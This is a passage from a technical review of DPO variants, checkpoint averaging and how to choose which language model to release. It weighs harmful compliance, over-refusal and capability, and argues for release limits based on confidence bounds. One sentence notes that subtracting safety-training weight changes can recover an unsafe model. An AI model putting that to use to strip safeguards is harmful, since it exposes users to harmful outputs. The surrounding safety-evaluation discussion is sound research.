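### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest controlled comparison. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with 20 losses, including plain DPO, and ran each five times. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and Li measured accuracy on GSM8K. Comparing 19 variants with DPO makes it likely that at least one will look better by chance, so Li counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

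No variant was significantly better than DPO. The table shows the variants discussed above and ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training and ranked first.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

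Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the data don't support the stronger claim that the variants are no better. Accuracy varied between DPO runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 4 points. ORPO and DPOP ranked highest, possibly because both help keep the chosen answer likely. This should matter most in mathematics, where few answers are correct, but the ranking doesn't prove the explanation.

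The seeds are also a problem. A software fault caused 12 of the 20 losses to end training with exactly the same loss value in all five runs, so it's unclear what the variation in their accuracy represents. Li fixed the fault and reran five methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6. This is better evidence for IPO than the main comparison, but at 7B the order reversed, with DPO at 83.9% and IPO at 81.4%.

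SimPO scored worst at 1.5B but best at 7B, where it reached 85.8%. Part of that lead came from formatting, since its score was 4.9 points lower under a more flexible rule for finding the answer. Its failure at 1.5B may also reflect the settings. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, which set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token between chosen and rejected responses. At that gap, a chosen token is on average about 148 times as likely as a rejected one. SimPO's developers used a beta of at least 2, which makes the target gap far smaller.

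Li's study did not measure safety or include SafeDPO, Balanced DPO or Suan, so it can't confirm or refute claims about their effect on harmful compliance. It does show how easily a gain of a few points can arise from a small number of runs, and most of the gains in Zhao and colleagues' table are that size.

A fair comparison between a new loss and plain DPO uses the same preference pairs and the same amount of tuning for both. The developer can train each method at several learning rates and betas, repeat the best settings with other seeds, and plot harmful compliance against over-refusal for every run, reporting capability as well. If tuned DPO reaches the same combinations of these three measures, the new loss hasn't improved the trade-off.

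## Averaging checkpoints and choosing which model to release

Changing the data or the loss means training again, but a developer who already has an SFT checkpoint and a DPO model can produce more candidates by averaging their weights. The developer then needs a rule for choosing among all the candidates.

### How averaging works

Weight averaging, also known as merging or model souping, mixes every weight in the SFT checkpoint with the corresponding weight in the DPO model:

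$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{DPO}}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the SFT checkpoint and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the DPO model. If a weight was 0.20 before DPO and 0.28 after, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 makes it 0.22. The result is one model of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run. The method relies on each weight playing much the same role in both models, which it does because DPO started from the SFT checkpoint and changed it only a little.

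The developer can trace a curve from the SFT checkpoint's scores to the DPO model's by building models at several values of $\alpha$ and testing each one. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each DPO run on mixed data gives only one point on such a curve. In an experiment on reinforcement learning for code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that averages of two checkpoints reproduced a trade-off that had otherwise taken a series of training runs to map.

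Averaging the DPO model's weights with the reference model's has roughly the same effect as raising beta. At DPO's exact optimum, the log-probability of an answer is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta$ plus a constant. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities, with a fraction $\alpha$ from the DPO model, would give $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha r/\beta$ plus a constant, which is the optimum for a beta of $\beta/\alpha$. An equal mix would then correspond to doubling beta. This is only a rough guide, because averaging weights is not the same as averaging log-probabilities and real runs don't reach the optimum.

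If every score changed in proportion to $\alpha$, an equal mix would keep half of DPO's gains and half of its losses. Averaging is more useful when the gains appear at low $\alpha$ and the losses appear only at high $\alpha$.

### Early evidence

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes and several other ways to limit forgetting. They mainly trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the best of several answers it had generated, then tested reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation. All the methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward, and averaging gave better trade-offs between the two than nearly all the others. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed data was four times the size of the alignment data.

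When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the layers, the reward and performance on the language tasks both improved, perhaps because they depend on the same basic features of words. They therefore gave each third of the model its own $\alpha$. On Zephyr-7B, a DPO model, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%, a gain equivalent to about ten of the 805 instructions.

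They recommend a mean $\alpha$ of 0.2, which in their formula gives the trained model a fifth of the weight. It would be surprising if such a small weight usually kept all of DPO's benefits, so a developer should test several values instead of copying theirs.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, had less success with simple averaging. They ran DPO on three models and averaged the weights of each with those of its starting checkpoint. The averaged models' scores differed from those of the DPO models by +0.2, −0.2 and −1.2 points on a set of benchmarks, and by −0.96, −1.65 and +0.02 on AlpacaEval 2. Two of the averaged models scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than their starting checkpoints. DPO had not lowered the mean benchmark score of any of the three models, so there was little loss to recover.

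Their alternative, online merging, mixes in the SFT weights at every training step:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta_t)+\alpha\,F(\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the ordinary training update, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, and $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step also pushes the model slightly further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took. The push repeats at every step, so $\alpha$ has to be tiny. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the benchmark averages by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points and the AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.05, 0.28 and 1.57. But online merging takes more memory, and trying another $\alpha$ means training again. The main results of both studies do not cover harmful requests.

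### Merging in recent models

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes merging a preference-trained model with an older checkpoint. Training with a variant of DPO had improved the 3B model in mathematics, code and instruction following, but had lowered its score on RULER, a test of handling long documents. The developers traced the loss to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, and noted that their preference data contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens. The SFT checkpoint came after that reasoning stage, so it was a poor choice for recovering the lost skill. The developers averaged the preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long documents well, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This restored the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

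Merging remained common in 2026. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes merging the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints as the final step. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes averaging the checkpoints from before and after short SFT stages, then continuing training from the average. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes DPO on Dolci, which contains no Wolof. A search over merging weights then favoured equal weights for the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model.

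These reports show that developers find merging useful, but not how much it helps. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports scores from a small search over averages of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The base model averaged 41.41% on six tasks and the fine-tuned one 41.37%. An $\alpha$ of 0.875 gave the best score, 41.50%, but 0.75 gave the worst, 41.33%. This erratic pattern is probably noise, and the report says the difference is too small to establish a general benefit.

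A developer can also train for two goals separately and add both sets of weight changes to the starting model. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this with helpfulness and harmlessness on GPT-2 Medium. With DPO, combining the changes lowered the helpfulness score from 0.668 to 0.641 and the harmlessness score from 0.645 to 0.619. With supervised fine-tuning, each score fell by more than 0.1. The smaller drop with DPO is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a safety component separately, but GPT-2 Medium is a very small model from 2019.

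### When averaging restores or removes refusals

The effect of averaging on safety depends largely on which of the two models is safer. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complied with 1.2% of one set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on doctor-patient conversations raised that rate to 38.9%. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original lowered it to 4.1% and kept the improvement on the medical task, measured by similarity to reference answers. Weighting the two models roughly equally worked best.

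The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and did not measure over-refusal. But a DPO model that has lost some of its refusals is in a similar position, because its SFT checkpoint is safer than the DPO model. If the developer used DPO to teach refusal, averaging with the SFT checkpoint would probably undo part of that training.

Mixing in a pretrained model is riskier, since it has had no training to refuse. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that scores for avoiding toxic text fell as the share of the pretrained model grew. It argues that such a mix is at least as safe as the pretrained model alone, but averaging does not guarantee this. In one of Farn and colleagues' experiments, the average of two Llama 3.1 models complied with fewer harmful requests than either of them. Since an average can fall outside the range of its sources, another might comply with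 more than either source.

Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. They recommend using safety data to choose how much each model contributes to the merge. A developer who merges in weights from another project should therefore run the full safety tests on the merged model, even if the other models in the merge are good. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that someone can also deliberately recover an unsafe model by subtracting the weight changes made by safety training.

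### Pareto frontiers

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a developer can discard the rest.

The candidates can include checkpoints from the middle of a run. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares six checkpoints from an SFT run with six from a DPO run in this way, and finds that the two methods offer different trade-offs. A frontier describes only the models and measures compared. Training on a new dataset may produce a model that dominates several old ones, and adding a new test may return a discarded model to the frontier.

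### Young's geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses geometry to work out what shape the frontier should have. The theory treats safety and a capability as two directions in the hidden states at one layer. Moving the hidden state along the unit vector $v$ makes the model safer, and moving it along the unit vector $c$ makes it more capable. Training shifts the hidden state by $\delta$, whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$. The safety gain is $\Delta_S=v\cdot\delta$ and the change in capability is $\Delta_C=c\cdot\delta$. If the angle between $v$ and $c$ is $\varphi$, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

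$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

This curve is part of an ellipse. Young defines the tax rate as $\tau=\cos^2\varphi$, so a model can gain $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ in safety with no change in capability. The table shows the results for a budget of 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Change in capability when training maximises safety | Safety gain with capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
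| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

According to the formula, safety and capability rise together when the angle is near 0° and conflict only when it is above 90°. Young instead describes an angle near 0° as the hardest case, in which any safety gain reduces capability. The tax rate doesn't distinguish conflict from agreement because it squares the cosine, so 60° and 120° have the same rate. A developer who measures these directions should report the cosine itself.

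The theory also predicts how well averaging should work. Suppose the angle is 120° and training has maximised safety, with a safety gain of 1 and a capability loss of 0.5. An equal average with the starting model halves these to 0.5 and 0.25. According to the formula, a different shift with the same capability loss of 0.25 could have gained 0.96 in safety. Young therefore calls averaging "good but not optimal". Null-space methods, such as the one in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), aim for no capability loss by restricting safety updates to directions that should leave other abilities unchanged.

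Young gives two reasons why the directions might overlap. Unrelated skills may overlap because a small model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and this overlap should shrink in larger models. Other skills may overlap by nature, as persuasive and manipulative writing do, and this overlap would remain in larger models. Plotting the tax on each task against model size would test this prediction, but the paper contains no experiments. Young notes that earlier findings fit the theory but would fit many others too.

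The theory assumes that:

- hidden states represent safety and capability as straight directions, with safety confined to one or a few of them
- the shift is small enough that these directions stay the same during training
- one average shift can stand for all prompts, which rules out conclusions about jailbreaks
- the penalty for leaving the reference model sets a fixed budget.

The last assumption fits DPO poorly, because beta does not cap how far the model moves. The assumption of straight directions is also doubtful. In a linear theory, an average always scores between its two source models. But Lin and colleagues improved two scores at once, and Farn and colleagues' Llama 3.1 average was safer than both of its sources.

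In another geometric account, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the loss of alignment grows with the square of the weight change. Halving the change would then keep half of any gain proportional to it but only a quarter of the loss, which would help explain why averaging can work so well. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the sensitive directions change during training, so measurements made beforehand could miss the damage. For now, these theories suggest what to measure but can't replace testing the candidates.

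### Choosing among five candidates

The numbers below are invented. The win rate is against the SFT checkpoint, and the fifth model is an equal average of the first two.

| Model | Win rate | Maths score | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 50% | 76% | 6% | 9% |
| Plain DPO | 74% | 71% | 15% | 4% |
| DPO with many safety pairs | 64% | 74% | 5% | 16% |
| DPO on repaired data | 63% | 75% | 6% | 8% |
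| Average of SFT and plain DPO | 61% | 75% | 9% | 6% |

No model dominates another, so all five are on the Pareto frontier. This is common with four measures, and it means the frontier alone is not enough to choose a model.

A simple score adds the first two columns and subtracts the last two. The totals, in table order, are 111, 126, 117, 124 and 121, so plain DPO scores highest. One point of win rate counts as much as one point of harmful compliance, so plain DPO's 24-point gain in win rate outweighs its helping with 15% of harmful requests. If harmful compliance counted 1.25 times as much as the other measures, the model trained on repaired data would score highest instead. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar objection to training on a single summed reward, and describes methods that keep safety above a threshold.

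Suppose the developer instead set three limits before training: a loss of at most 2 points in maths, at most 7% harmful compliance and at most 10% over-refusal. Plain DPO fails on maths and harmful compliance, the model with many safety pairs fails on over-refusal, and the averaged model fails on harmful compliance. The SFT checkpoint and the model trained on repaired data both pass. The developer selects the model trained on repaired data because it has the higher win rate.

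In this example, repairing the data gives a better model than reducing the damage by averaging, and another value of $\alpha$ would probably not change that. If harmful compliance and win rate both change linearly between the SFT checkpoint and the equal average, harmful compliance would reach 7% at an $\alpha$ of about 0.17, where the win rate would be only about 54%.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same order when selecting training examples. It first applies thresholds, including one for over-refusal, then finds the Pareto frontier among the remaining examples. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a safety target as a test plus a tolerated rate. It measures the alignment tax only once a model has reached that target, so a developer can't make the tax look small by leaving the model unsafe.

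### Why limits should apply to confidence bounds

The developer should compare each limit with the worst value that is plausible given the data, such as a one-sided 95% confidence bound, because a measured rate of 6% does not by itself show that the true rate is below 7%. The table makes this comparison for the repaired-data model, assuming that test items are independent and, for maths, that 11.7% of answers changed, as in the earlier GSM8K example.

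| Measure | Limit | Measured | Bound from a typical test | Items needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths loss | 2 points | 1 point | 2.5 points (1,319 problems) | about 3,200 |
| Harmful compliance | 7% | 6% | 8.7% (300 requests) | about 1,800 |
| Over-refusal | 10% | 8% | 11.3% (250 requests) | about 600 |

Tests of typical size have not yet shown that the selected model meets any of the three limits. The developer needs more test items or a model that falls further within the limits.

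If limits applied to the measured values, a smaller test would make it easier for a bad model to pass. A model with a true harmful compliance rate of 8% has about a 30% chance of scoring 7% or less on 300 requests. If five such models are each tested on a separate set of 300 requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%. Averaging makes this problem worse because it produces new candidates easily. The developer should therefore choose a model on one set of prompts and confirm the choice once on another.

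The bounds in the table cover only the sampling of test items, not errors by the judge. Results from other training seeds help show whether a recipe is reliable, but the tests have to be run on the exact weights that would be released.

### Who sets the limits

Tests can estimate how often a model helps with harmful requests, but the people responsible for the product's effects should decide what rate is acceptable. They should take advice from specialists in the relevant harms and from people who know the users. The training team can explain what is achievable, but it shouldn't set the limits alone, because it has a stake in its model being released.

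The right limits depend on how the model will be used. Over-refusal is more acceptable in a homework tutor for children than in an assistant for security researchers, who often ask legitimate questions that look harmful. A 7% limit on harmful compliance could be far too loose if the harmful answers include working instructions for a weapon, so severe harms need a separate, much stricter limit.

Capability limits can be relative to the SFT checkpoint, but safety also needs an absolute limit. Otherwise, a developer could release a very unsafe model on the grounds that its SFT checkpoint was just as unsafe. If no candidate passes, the developer can repair the data further or keep the SFT checkpoint, if that checkpoint passes. Anyone who relaxes a limit after seeing the scores should record the change and the reason.

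### What a release report should contain

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, preference and usefulness together, and a release report should present them together too. It should let an outsider check both the scores and the decision, which requires:

1. The exact checkpoint, its SFT baseline, the preference data and any repairs to it, the training settings and, for a merged model, every source and its weight.
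2. All the candidates that the developer tested, including those that failed, with their scores on the same measures.
3. The win rate with and without length correction, and the average length of the answers.
4. The change on each capability test, with its confidence interval and the share of unreadable answers.
5. Harmful compliance by topic, type of wording and severity, alongside over-refusal on matching harmless requests.
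6. The judge models and the results of the human checks on them.
7. The limits, who set them and when, the confidence bound for each one, and any exceptions.
8. Separate results for the model alone and for the complete product with its filters.
9. Uses, languages and kinds of attack that the tests did not cover.
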